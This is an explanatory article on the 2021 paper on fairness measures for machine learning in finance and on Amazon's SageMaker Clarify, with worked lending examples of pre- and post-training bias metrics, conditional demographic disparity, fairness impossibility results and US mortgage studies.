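# Krishnaram Kenthapadi and colleagues on fairness measures for machine learning in finance

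## Why the paper was written, and who wrote it (2020–2021)

Banks and other lenders have long used statistical scores to decide who gets credit. Many now build those scores with machine learning, in which software infers a rule from past cases instead of an analyst writing one. Such a rule can turn down one group of people far more often than another even if nobody intended it. Researchers had proposed many numerical measures of unfairness between groups, but the financial industry had not agreed on which to use. In *Fairness measures for machine learning in finance*, Das, Donini and colleagues (2021) propose that lenders check for bias at several stages, computing some measures on the data before building a model and others on the model's predictions. They also discuss how the measures relate to US discrimination law.

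Consensus is hard to reach here because the measures rest on different ideas of fairness. Amazon built the same measures into SageMaker Clarify, a tool from its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Pre-training Bias Metrics*, part of AWS's documentation for the tool, gives the example of small-business lending to two age groups, the middle-aged and everyone else. One might want both groups to receive the same number of loans. But if 600 middle-aged people and 200 others apply, and the lender grants 100 loans to each group, the approval rates are 17% and 50%. If the lender equalises the rates instead, someone can fairly object that the share of applicants who can repay differs between the groups. These ideas of fairness "cannot all be satisfied simultaneously", according to AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, so the lender has to choose among them and needs reasons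 for the choice.

### How a lending model works

A lender starts with a table of past applications, with one row per applicant. Most columns, called features, hold facts such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and the amount requested. Another column holds the outcome the lender wants to predict, called the observed label, which is 1 for a favourable outcome and 0 for an unfavourable one. The meaning of "favourable" varies between datasets, and the difference matters a good deal. In some datasets a 1 means that the borrower repaid, while in others it means only that somebody at the bank approved the loan.

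During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings so that the model predicts the observed labels from the features as closely as possible. The lender usually holds back part of the table to test the finished model on applicants whose outcomes it already knows. The model gives each applicant a score, typically an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender picks a cut-off. An applicant who scores 0.73 gets a predicted label of 1, and the loan, if the cut-off is 0.70, but gets a 0 and a refusal if it is 0.75. The cut-off depends on how much risk the lender will accept, and a lender that loses a lot on each default will set it high.

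Comparing the predicted label with the observed one gives four possible results. For a loan, with repayment as the observed label, they are:

- a true positive: the model approves someone who repaid;
- a false positive: the model approves someone who defaulted;
- a true negative: the model rejects someone who defaulted;
- a false negative: the model rejects someone who repaid.

A false positive costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they cannot repay. A false negative mostly hurts the applicant, who would have repaid the loan but doesn't get it. Overall accuracy, the share of predictions that match the record, counts both errors together, so it doesn't show which one the model is making.

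An invented example shows why this matters for fairness. It has 100 past borrowers from the advantaged group, a, and 100 from the disadvantaged group, d. In each group, 70 repaid and 30 defaulted.

| Result | Group a | Group d |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 54 |
| False positives | 8 | 2 |
| True negatives | 22 | 28 |
| False negatives | 10 | 16 |

The model predicts correctly for 82 people in each group, so a lender that checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. But it approves 68 people from group a and 56 from group d, although the two groups repaid at the same rate. Of the 70 good borrowers in each group, it rejects 10 in group a and 16 in group d.

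Real models can be just as lopsided. In the AWS post *Learn how Amazon SageMaker Clarify helps detect bias*, two of the finance article's authors, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and Michele Donini, and a colleague describe a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It made 679 false negatives and 10 false positives among women, and 3,678 false negatives and 84 false positives among men. For both sexes, nearly all the errors were unfavourable predictions for people who did earn more than $50,000. If a company used such predictions to decide who receives a discount, one of the uses the post suggests, those people would miss out.

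### Where bias gets in

Some unfairness comes from which people are in the training data. AWS's *New*, the post that launched Clarify, illustrates the problem with card fraud. If 100 transactions out of 100,000 are fraudulent, a model that calls every transaction legitimate is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud. The same arithmetic applies to small groups of people. If group d makes up 2% of the applicants, a model can be wrong about half of the group and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy, so training does little to correct those errors. AWS's *Pre-training Data Bias* gives the example of a model trained mostly on data from middle-aged people, which may be less accurate for the young and the old.

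Lending has its own sampling problem, because a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Applicants it refused are missing from the repayment records, so if it refused group d more often, group d is underrepresented. The people from group d who do appear are also unusual, since they passed a stricter screen. A new model trained on these records then determines who enters the next round of records, and the gap can persist through several generations of models.

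Labels are the second way bias can enter a model, and probably the harder one to detect. Suppose that 100 people from group d applied and 60 of them would have repaid, but the loan officers, out of prejudice or habit, approved only 40, all of them good risks. If the lender uses those approvals as its observed labels, the table has 40 ones and 60 zeros. A model that reproduces the table perfectly has no false positives or false negatives against that record, but of every 100 applicants it turns away 20 who would have repaid. A check that takes the observed labels as the truth cannot find this error, however carefully the lender runs it. This is a good reason to examine the labels themselves before training, as the article's sequence has the lender do.

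Using repayment as the label helps only partly. If a bank charged group d higher interest in the past, some of the group's defaults may come from the higher interest rather than the borrowers' habits.

The last way bias can enter a model is through its features. A lender can delete race or sex from the table, and the model may still recover much of the information from other columns. In a segregated city, a postcode is a strong indicator of race, and the applicant's school or the shops where they spend money may be weaker ones. Practitioners call such a feature a proxy. Deleting proxies as well is difficult because many of them also help predict repayment. Income differs between groups, but it also affects whether a person can afford a loan, and few people would want a lender to ignore it. It is less clear whether a lender should use postcodes. A measure of bias is not enough to determine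 which features a lender may reasonably keep.

Zafar, Donini and their co-author point out in the AWS post that the algorithm can favour some groups even when the training set represents everyone well. A lender therefore has to measure bias again after training the model.

### The law as lenders understood it

In 2021 US lenders worked with two legal concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for instance by setting a higher cut-off for women. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate.

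A model that never receives the applicant's race can still raise a question of disparate impact, partly because other inputs can act as proxies for race. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias* states that bias of this type might not come from the model, but that an analysis of the model's predictions might still detect it. Detecting a gap does not by itself show that a lender broke the law. Microsoft (2020), in a white paper on fairness in lending with the accounting firm EY, described its own framework of unfairness as "distinct, but intertwined with" antidiscrimination law, and warned readers not to take the paper as legal advice.

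### Amazon's interest, and the ten authors

By the end of 2020 the financial industry had started to want tools for measuring the fairness of its models. That December, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop called *Fair AI in Finance*. Its organisers gave ethical reasons for fairness first, and then the regulatory reason that financial firms had to prove their models were unbiased. Amazon launched Clarify the same month.

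In *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021), Hardt, Chen and other Amazon engineers described what customers had been doing without such a tool. A bank's data scientists first had to turn internal compliance rules into code that measured bias, then write more code to run the tests at each step of model-building. They assembled reports by hand from screenshots for the risk team, auditors and outside regulators. Once the model was in use, they had to repeat the tests from time to time in case the applicants had changed. Open-source packages for measuring bias existed, but customers found them tedious to fit together and often slow. Hardt and colleagues left the choice of measure to "human judgement", and the finance article offers guidance on that choice for one industry.

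The two papers come from largely the same people. The finance article has ten authors: Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Sanjiv Das, Zafar, Donini, Jason Gelman, Kevin Haas, Mila Hardt, Jared Katzman, Pedro Larroy and Pinar Yilmaz. All but Katzman are also among the Clarify paper's 21 authors, where Mila Hardt is listed as Michaela. The launch post thanks six of them by name. So most of the people recommending a sequence of measures were also building a product that computes them. This does not make the advice wrong, but readers should know about the connection.

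The article lists its ten authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed what. Kenthapadi's name often comes up in connection with the article, but its claims are joint, and the author list doesn't attribute any of them to Kenthapadi alone.

Amazon Science's *Amazon panel to host virtual event on fairness in AI*, about a discussion held during the 2020 NeurIPS conference, lists Kenthapadi as "principal applied scientist, AWS AI". On the biographical page *Krishnaram Kenthapadi*, Kenthapadi reports leading Amazon's work on fairness, explainability and privacy for its AI platform, and shaping Clarify from inception to launch. Before joining Amazon, Kenthapadi worked at LinkedIn and led the deployment there of a fairness-aware search tool for recruiters. Kenthapadi later became Chief AI Officer and Chief Scientist at Fiddler AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI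 systems, and then Chief Scientist for Clinical AI at Oracle Health.

Das, who brought the finance expertise, was a professor of finance and data science at Santa Clara University and an Amazon Scholar, the company's title for academics who work with it alongside a university post. In *Bio*, Das also mentions an earlier career in derivatives at Citibank and a seat on the advisory board of the journal that published the article.

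While working with the Clarify team, Das reviewed the research literature and came across a paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute, according to Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability*. The Oxford group had compared technical definitions of fairness with European non-discrimination law and found a wide gap. They proposed conditional demographic disparity (CDD) as the measure that overlapped most with the law. CDD compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances within subgroups of similar cases. Amazon adopted it for Clarify, and Das called it "my favorite metric in the product".

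The article appeared in 2021 in the *Journal of Financial Data Science*, volume 3, issue 4, pages 33 to 64. Amazon also distributed a white paper under the same title, which it lists without a date in the slides for AWS's *Bias detection and explainability in ML* (2022). The same slides list a separate general guide, the white paper *Amazon AI Fairness and Explainability*. Hardt and colleagues refer readers to that guide, not the finance paper, for the definitions of some additional measures.

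## The measures, before and after training

Most of the measures are simple arithmetic on counts of people, so one invented lender can illustrate them. Hardt and colleagues give formulas for the main ones in the Clarify paper. AWS's documentation covers the others and refers readers to the finance article for more.

The lender has records of 1,000 applicants, 800 from group a and 200 from group d. The observed label is 1 if a loan officer approved the application and 0 if the officer refused it. The officers approved 560 people from group a and 100 from group d. Unlike repayment, the officer's decision is on record for all 1,000 applicants.

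### Before training

Class imbalance is the size of group a minus the size of group d, divided by the total: (800 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.60. Zero would mean the groups were equal in size. The metric ignores outcomes, and 0.60 is not a sign of wrongdoing, since group d may be a fifth of the local population. The imbalance matters to the lender because the model will have only 200 cases from which to learn about group d. AWS also suggests calculating the metric for positive labels alone, which here gives (560 − 100) / 660 = 0.70, so group d makes up a smaller share of successful applicants than of all applicants.

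The difference in proportions of labels compares the share of each group labeled 1. Here it is 560/800 − 100/200 = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A model that copies the officers' decisions will copy this gap. We can't tell from this number whether the gap comes from prejudice, lower incomes or the kinds of loan people asked for, so Hardt and colleagues say some gaps may need investigation before anyone trains a model.

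Clarify also offers five measures of the distance between two groups' outcomes: Kullback-Leibler divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, the Lp-norm, total variation distance and Kolmogorov-Smirnov. They are most useful when there are more than two possible outcomes. AWS's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)* gives the example of a college that rejects 40% of one group, waitlists 40% and accepts 20%, while the other group's figures are 20%, 10% and 70%. The metric is the largest gap, which is 0.50, in acceptances. With yes-or-no labels, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and total variation distance both give the lender's 0.20 again, but without a sign to show which group is ahead.

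### After training

The lender now trains a model on these records and, to keep the example small, runs it on the same 1,000 people. The model approves 600 people from group a and 90 from group d.

| Model's decision | Group a | Group d |
|---|---|---|
| Approves, label 1 (true positive) | 520 | 75 |
| Approves, label 0 (false positive) | 80 | 15 |
| Refuses, label 0 (true negative) | 160 | 85 |
| Refuses, label 1 (false negative) | 40 | 25 |

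The main post-training metrics follow from these eight numbers. The results in the last column come from unrounded figures.

| Metric | Group a | Group d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in predicted approval rates (a − d) | 600/800 = 0.75 | 90/200 = 0.45 | 0.30 |
| DI ratio (d ÷ a) | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Recall difference (a − d) | 520/560 = 0.93 | 75/100 = 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Specificity difference (d − a) | 160/240 = 0.67 | 85/100 = 0.85 | 0.18 |
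| Precision difference (a − d) | 520/600 = 0.87 | 75/90 = 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy difference (a − d) | 680/800 = 0.85 | 160/200 = 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Treatment equality (d − a) | 40/80 = 0.50 | 25/15 = 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Difference in conditional acceptance (a − d) | 560/600 = 0.93 | 100/90 = 1.11 | −0.18 |

The model widened the gap in approval rates from 0.20 in the officers' labels to 0.30 in its predictions, approving 40 more people from group a than the officers did and 10 fewer from group d. The DI ratio, which divides group d's approval rate by group a's, is 0.60 for the predictions. That is well under 0.80, the warning line in a rule of thumb from US employment law. Neither the difference nor the ratio accounts for who was qualified, and the two can give quite different impressions when approvals are rare. If a lender approved 3% of one group and 1% of the other, the difference would be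 only 0.02 but the ratio would be 0.33.

Recall is the share of people with label 1 in the record whom the model approves. The model refuses 7% of such people in group a and 25% in group d. If group d had the same recall as group a, about 18 more of its members would get loans. Specificity is the share of people with label 0, those the officers had refused, whom the model also refuses. The model is stricter with group d here too, approving 15% of these people compared with a third in group a.

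Accuracy differs by only five percentage points between the groups, a gap that a busy reviewer might well accept. Treatment equality, which Hardt and colleagues define through the ratio of false negatives to false positives, shows a difference that accuracy misses. In group a, the model makes two undeserved approvals for every undeserved refusal, whereas in group d, undeserved refusals outnumber undeserved approvals by 25 to 15.

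Precision is the share of the model's approvals that the record supports. Amazon calls the gap in precision the "difference in acceptance rates", which is confusing because a reader would expect that to mean the 0.30 in the table's top row. The gap of 0.03 amounts to three people in group d, and which group it suggests is favored is open to argument. AWS's *Difference in Acceptance Rates (DAR)* treats a positive value as possible bias against group d, because the group has relatively more false positives. An older test, from the economist Gary Becker, supports the opposite reading. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) explain in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that Becker expected a lender with a double standard to approve only the safest minority applicants, whose loans would then have a higher repayment rate. If the labels recorded repayment, lower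 precision for group d would suggest leniency toward that group, if anything. Both readings have some merit, since a false positive can help or harm the borrower.

Jung and colleagues add that Becker's test can mislead. In their example, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone with a chance above 90% applies a single standard, yet its black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers.

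Conditional acceptance divides the number of approvals in the record by the number the model makes for each group. A value above 1 means that the model approves fewer people from that group than the officers did. The value is 0.93 for group a and 1.11 for group d, so the difference in conditional acceptance, a minus d, is −0.18. According to AWS's summary table of post-training metrics, a negative difference indicates possible bias against group a. According to AWS's page on the metric, *Difference in Conditional Acceptance (DCAcc)*, it indicates possible bias against group d. The second interpretation matches the arithmetic, so a lender that relied on the summary table would suspect bias against the wrong group.

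Two more of Clarify's measures don't fit in the table. According to AWS, the counterfactual flip test checks whether the model treats members of group d differently from similar members of group a, so it comes closer than the other measures to comparing individuals. Generalised entropy measures how unevenly the model's predictions distribute benefits among people.

### Conditional demographic disparity

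CDD is meant to separate a gap in treatment from a gap in what people applied for, which none of the measures so far can do. The calculation starts with group d's share of the refusals minus its share of the approvals. The officers refused 340 people, including 100 from group d, and approved 660, also including 100 from group d. The disparity in the labels is therefore 100/340 − 100/660 = 0.14.

The lender then picks an attribute that might explain the gap, such as the type of loan, splits the applicants by it and repeats the calculation within each subgroup.

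| | Group a approved | Group d approved | Group d's share of refusals | Group d's share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 480 of 600 | 40 of 50 | 10/130 = 7.7% | 40/520 = 7.7% |
| Type 2 | 80 of 200 | 60 of 150 | 90/210 = 42.9% | 60/140 = 42.9% |
| All loans | 560 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 100/340 = 29.4% | 100/660 = 15.2% |

Group d's two shares are equal for each loan type, so both disparities are zero. CDD is the average of these disparities, weighted by the number of applicants: (650 × 0 + 350 × 0) / 1,000 = 0. Each disparity has to use group d's shares within the subgroup, which here is a loan type. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* omits group d from its subgroup formula, which, taken literally, would compare loan types instead of groups of people.

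The officers approved 80% of type 1 applications and 40% of type 2 applications in both groups. But three quarters of group a applied for type 1, and three quarters of group d applied for type 2. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)* applies the same formula to a model's decisions. Suppose the model approves 510 people from group a and 40 from group d for type 1 loans, and 90 and 50 for type 2. The overall disparity in its predictions is 110/310 − 90/690 = 0.22. Within the two loan types it is 0.03 and 0.12, with a weighted average of 0.06. Loan type explains all of the gap in the officers' decisions but only part of the gap in the model's. This difference is more useful than either overall figure to a lender deciding whether to use the model.

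In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) proposed CDD as statistical evidence for EU courts, which decide discrimination cases one at a time and without fixed thresholds. The European Court of Justice has described a "gold standard" of comparing the people who lose out under a rule with the people who benefit. But courts have often considered only those who lose out, asking whether the protected group makes up most of them. That test works tolerably well for women, who are about half the population, but it fails for minorities. In the lender's records, group d makes up 29% of the refusals. Even if the officers had refused all 200 of its members, the group would have made up only 45%.

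CDD compares both sides, so a group's small size doesn't hide the disparity. Wachter and colleagues credit the idea of conditioning to Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders, who proposed it as a test in 2013. Wachter and colleagues proposed reporting the size of the disparity instead of a pass or fail, and leaving the verdict to judges.

Their main illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. In data from six departments, women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted. When Wachter and colleagues weighted the departments by number of applicants, the figures became 40% and 42%, a slight advantage for women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people. They had the higher admission rate in only four of the six departments, according to the table that Wachter and colleagues reprint, although Hardt and colleagues write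 that they had it in every department. An average can hide such differences, and Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group separately if there was good reason to suspect bias against it before anyone looked at the data.

The Berkeley case is also why Das likes CDD. Das told Amazon Science that CDD let the Clarify team see when an apparent bias "was not truly a bias" but appeared because nobody had checked for Simpson's paradox.

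### When the explanation is itself discriminatory

A CDD of zero means that loan type accounts for the gap, but it doesn't show why so many people in group d applied for type 2. Suppose 100 of those 150 people had asked for type 1 and branch staff talked them into type 2. Without this steering, and with the same approval rates, group d would have had 150 type 1 applicants with 120 approvals and 50 type 2 applicants with 20. That makes 140 approvals out of 200, or 70%, the same as group a's rate. So even though CDD is zero, the steering caused the entire gap, and group d got 40 fewer loans because of it.

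Jung and colleagues call this problem included-variable bias. One of their examples is the US Supreme Court case Griggs v. Duke Power, about an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The diploma had little to do with job performance, and requiring it kept out many black workers. An analyst who compared only people with the same education would have found little or no racial gap, because the diploma rule produced the gap. Similarly, a study of redlining, the refusal of mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, would find no discrimination if it controlled for neighbourhood.

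Their remedy is to control only for each person's estimated risk. A lender would estimate every applicant's chance of default from all the available information and then compare approval rates among people with similar chances. This would compare the steered applicants with people of equal risk from group a, whatever loan they applied for.

The method needs repayment data, which the lender lacks for people it refused. It can also give wrong results if officers relied on something the data don't record.

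Conditioning on the wrong attribute can hide discrimination, and conditioning on nothing can suggest it where there is none. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper mainly about demographic targets for generative AI, argues that for conditional measures in general, the reasons for choosing a variable have to come from outside the mathematics. Wachter and colleagues would leave the choice to courts. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) tested a bias-reducing algorithm on three standard datasets. It performed differently on each, and they concluded that legal fairness depends on the case and on the justification offered.

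None of these measures can detect discrimination that happens before people apply. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a model can meet a fairness criterion among applicants despite such discrimination. If a branch discourages members of group d from applying, they never appear in the table of 1,000.

### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

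Even a lender with well-chosen subgroups can't close every gap between them at once. Suppose it wants recall and precision to both be 90% in each group. In group a, 560 people have label 1, so the model must approve 504 of them. For those 504 to be 90% of its approvals, it must also approve 56 of the 240 people with label 0, a false positive rate of 23%. In group d, the model must approve 90 of the 100 people with label 1 and 10 of the 100 with label 0, a false positive rate of 10%.

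Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general equation:

False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group with label 1. It is 0.70 in group a and 0.50 in group d, so p / (1 − p) is 2.33 in group a and 1 in group d. If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rate in group a must be 2.33 times the rate in group d. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the model is extreme, such as one that never approves anyone with label 0.

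Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that its error rates were worse for black defendants, and its maker replied that its precision was about the same for both races. Both were right about the data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because those rates differed, equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

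Equal approval rates can also conflict with equal error rates. If a model had 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate in both of the lender's groups, it would approve 69% of group a and 55% of group d. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, only random selection equalises approval rates and both error rates.

These results take the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their behaviour in response to the classifier, which can make the base rates equal. But in some cases this works only if the rewards differ between the groups, which many people would call unfair in itself. A lender can also aim for small gaps instead of none. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) finds that approximate fairness is possible but reduces predictive power, and the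 loss grows as the base rates move apart. It also proves that no finite checklist of criteria, even one as long as Clarify's, can certify a model as fair.

Amazon relies on human judgement to choose among the measures, and AWS tells customers to consult "appropriate stakeholders". This is sensible, since no formula can decide whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a bad loan, but it gives the lender a lot of freedom. Wachter and colleagues warn that a company could game the choice of metric. The invented lender could truthfully report a precision gap of 0.03 and an accuracy gap of 0.05 without mentioning that its model refuses a quarter of the people in group d whom its own officers had approved. This would be harder if the lender had to name its measures before seeing the results.

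## From the paper to credit data and to Clarify, 2021–2026

"Fairness Measures for Machine Learning in Finance" sets out an order for using the measures. The lender measures bias in the data, makes simple corrections to the data, trains the model, measures bias in the predictions, and adjusts the model if a gap remains. In training slides from 2022, AWS recommended a similar order, with a final evaluation before the model qualifies for use.

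In the abstract, the authors call their test data "a standard dataset" without naming it. A demonstration on one dataset can show that the order works, but not that another order would do worse. The reasons for using this order are mostly practical. Counting labels takes almost no effort, and a problem in the data is easier to fix before anyone has built a model on it.

### Correcting the data and the model

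Reweighing, one of the simplest corrections, leaves the records unchanged but gives some of them more weight in training. The invented lender's officers approved 70% of group a and 50% of group d. Each approved member of group d therefore counts as 1.32 people and each refused member as 0.68. In group a, the weights are 0.94 for approved members and 1.13 for refused members. Both groups then have a weighted approval rate of 66%, so features that merely signal group membership are less useful to the algorithm for predicting approval.

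A lender that corrects the labels for training but tests the model against the uncorrected ones may find a gap in precision between groups that the correction itself created. Suppose the new model approves 66% of each group, which is 132 people in group d. The officers approved only 100 people in that group, so at least 32 of the model's approvals count as false positives, even if all 32 people would have repaid. Group d's precision can't be higher than 76%, while group a's could reach 100%, because the model approves 528 people there and the officers approved 560.

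*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) compares six corrections of a more elaborate kind with four ordinary classifiers. Two of the corrections change the data. "Learning fair representations" re-encodes each applicant's data to hide the group while keeping as much other information as possible. The "disparate impact remover" shifts feature values until the two groups' distributions match, so that an applicant with a middling income for group d looks the same as one with a middling income for group a.

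Two more of the six methods work during training. Alekh Agarwal and colleagues' method retrains the model repeatedly, increasing the penalty for errors that widen the gap. AdaFair combines many small models into one, giving extra weight to people whom the combined model has so far treated unfairly. The remaining two alter finished predictions, partly at random, to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

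The study relies mainly on preliminary results to select models and fairness measures. That is reasonable for researchers, but it would let a lender choose the metric that favors it, as Wachter and colleagues warned. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues also found that a method that performs best on one dataset may not do so on another.

A lender can also keep its usual algorithm and search for better settings. *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, a tutorial for the open-source machine-learning library AutoGluon, applies this approach to German credit data. The software trains the model repeatedly, using each result to pick the next settings, and looks for the most accurate version whose gap stays within a set limit. Someone still has to choose the limit and the measure it applies to.

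Adjusting the model at the end is legally risky. Lowering the cut-off for group d alone would close the invented model's recall gap, but it could count as disparate treatment.

### Explanations and causes

The finance article also covers explainability, which here means working out how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Its case study illustrates how closely explainability is tied to fairness. Clarify calculates these contributions with SHAP, a method that uses the Shapley value from game theory. Hardt and colleagues describe the features as players in a game whose payout is the model's score.

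Suppose the average applicant's score is 0.60. For one applicant, adding only their income to the calculation raises the score to 0.70, adding only their savings raises it to 0.65, and adding both raises it to 0.80. Income contributes 0.10 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.125. The value for savings is 0.075 by the same reasoning, and the two add up to 0.20, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. With 50 features, there are about a quadrillion combinations to try, so Clarify approximates the Shapley values.

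Because the values add up, a lender can average them within each group and see which features account for the difference in average scores. If postcode accounts for most of it, the lender knows to examine that feature first.

The article also discusses causality, which raises the harder question of whether the lender would have decided differently if the same person had belonged to the other group. The answer depends on what else would have changed. In the earlier example, branch staff steered members of group d into type 2 loans, but officers approved both groups at the same rate for each loan type. Switching an applicant's group while holding the loan type fixed therefore doesn't change the approval rate. If the loan type can change too, the comparison reveals the 40 lost loans. So the lender needs a theory of how group membership affects the other features, which a table of applicants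 doesn't provide. Hardt and colleagues call causal techniques "promising alternatives" to the usual group measures.

### The German credit example

In the Clarify paper, Hardt and colleagues demonstrated the software on 1,000 German credit applications, each labelled as good or poor credit. This may not be the finance article's "standard dataset", so the results below apply only to the Clarify paper. They trained a model with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and compared foreign workers (group d) with everyone else.

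| Metric | Value |
|---|---|
| Class imbalance | −0.94 |
| Difference in proportions of labels (a − d) | −0.055 |
| Difference in predicted approval rates (a − d) | 0.27 |
| DI ratio (d ÷ a) | 0.73 |
| Recall difference (a − d) | 0.13 |
| Precision difference (a − d) | −0.19 |

They saw that the data were very unbalanced but found the small gap in labels encouraging, and then trained the model. Afterwards they noted the low DI ratio and the lower recall and higher precision for foreign workers, and wrote that corrective steps could reduce the bias before deployment.

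These numbers imply that the model approved everyone in group a, or nearly everyone, which the authors don't discuss. Group d's approval rate is 0.73 times group a's and also 0.27 below it, so 0.27 is 27% of group a's rate, and that rate must be about 1. The published results also have a blank for a metric that divides by the number of people the model rejected in each group, as one would expect if that number was zero.

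A class imbalance of −0.94 means that group a makes up only 3% of the data. That would be about 30 people in the full dataset, but the authors computed these results on validation data, the part they held back for testing, and don't give its size. If they held back 200 applications, a common share of the dataset, group a had six members. The published approval and error figures would then fit if four of the six had good credit and the model approved all six, while among the 194 foreign workers 140 had good credit and the model approved 142. The figures would fit equally well if all these counts were halved, with only three people in group a.

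Group a had only six people, so a single decision could change the result substantially. If the model had refused one of them, the DI ratio would have been 0.88, above the 0.80 warning line. If it had refused two, the ratio would have been 1.10 and group a would have looked like the disadvantaged one. Even if the model approved both groups at the same underlying rate of 73%, it would approve all six people about 15% of the time. The example works as a demonstration of the software, but it is poor evidence that the model was biased. It would have been sensible to find more people for group a before correcting anything.

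Clarify has a safeguard against small samples when it monitors a model in use, but the safeguard would not have helped much here. The user sets an acceptable range for a metric, and Clarify checks whether that range overlaps a 95% confidence interval for the new value. It computes the interval by bootstrapping, or drawing repeatedly from the same records. Redrawing from six approvals produces only approvals, so the interval would leave out most of the uncertainty about group a.

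The group labels may also be wrong, since it would be surprising if 97% of a German bank's credit applicants were foreign workers. If the dataset's documentation swapped the two codes, the few people the model always approved would be the foreign workers, and the apparent bias would be reversed. Anyone reusing the example should first compare the codes with the statistician Ulrike Grömping's published correction of the dataset.

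The three features most important to the model's predictions were having very little savings, the size of the loan and its duration. Hardt and colleagues averaged importance over all applicants, so the ranking doesn't show which features produced the gap between the groups.

### Mortgage applications in the United States

Sanjiv Das later applied fairness metrics to a much larger body of lending records. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Das, Stanton and Wallace (2023) analysed US mortgage applications from 2009 to 2015, which lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The data were imbalanced by sex and especially by minority status, which can make a model's predictions worse for women and minorities. They concluded that lenders had mostly treated applicants fairly, both as groups and as individuals. However, lenders had rejected some women and minority applicants while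 lending to otherwise similar men or non-minority applicants nearby, and the three authors thought this deserved more study. They also found that modern machine learning predicted much better than logistic regression, the industry's standard method, but was harder to explain to rejected applicants, regulators and courts.

The "otherwise similar" condition is difficult to meet with these records. HMDA data include credit scores only from 2018, according to *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper by Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues. Two applicants who look alike in the earlier data may have looked quite different to the lender.

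Elzayn and colleagues tested six definitions of fairness on about 211.8 million applications from 2004 to 2023. To find out who repaid, they matched approved applications to the records of companies that collect mortgage payments, which gave them 39.3 million loans. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years, as 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers did.

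The matching doesn't help with rejected applicants, whose repayment nobody observes. For some of the tests, the researchers therefore looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender. If one lender refused and another approved, the applicant was probably close to the cut-off, and the loan's later history shows whether the refusal was a mistake. HMDA data don't identify applicants, so the researchers used an algorithm to group applications that seemed to come from the same person. They checked the groups using the fact that nobody can take out two first mortgages on one property, and they estimate that over 92% of the groups contain only one person's applications.

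The table gives their results for Black applicants compared with white applicants. It splits one of the six definitions, equalized odds, into its two halves. The last column concerns an imaginary lender that approves everyone below a certain risk of default and ignores race.

| Definition | What it compares | Result for Black applicants | Would the imaginary lender pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Denial rates | Denied more often | No |
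| Predictive parity | Default rates among borrowers | Defaulted more often, by 2 to 13 percentage points depending on the year | No |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates among borrowers near the cut-off | Defaulted more often, which suggests a slightly looser standard | Yes |
| Equality of opportunity | Denials among people who repaid | Denied more often | No |
| Equality of goodwill | Approvals among people who defaulted | About equal | No |
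| Conditional statistical parity | Denial rates among similar applicants | Denied more often | No |
| Representativeness | Share of approvals against share of the lowest-risk applicants | Slightly over-represented | No |

Several of these measures closely resemble Clarify's metrics. Statistical parity is the difference in approval rates, equality of opportunity corresponds to the recall difference, and equality of goodwill corresponds to the specificity difference. With so many applications, chance is no longer the main problem, but whether lending looks fair still depends on the definition used. Among applicants who went on to repay, Black applicants were six percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had all their applications approved. Near the cut-off, though, Black borrowers defaulted more than white borrowers, the opposite of what one would expect if lenders had held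 them to a higher standard.

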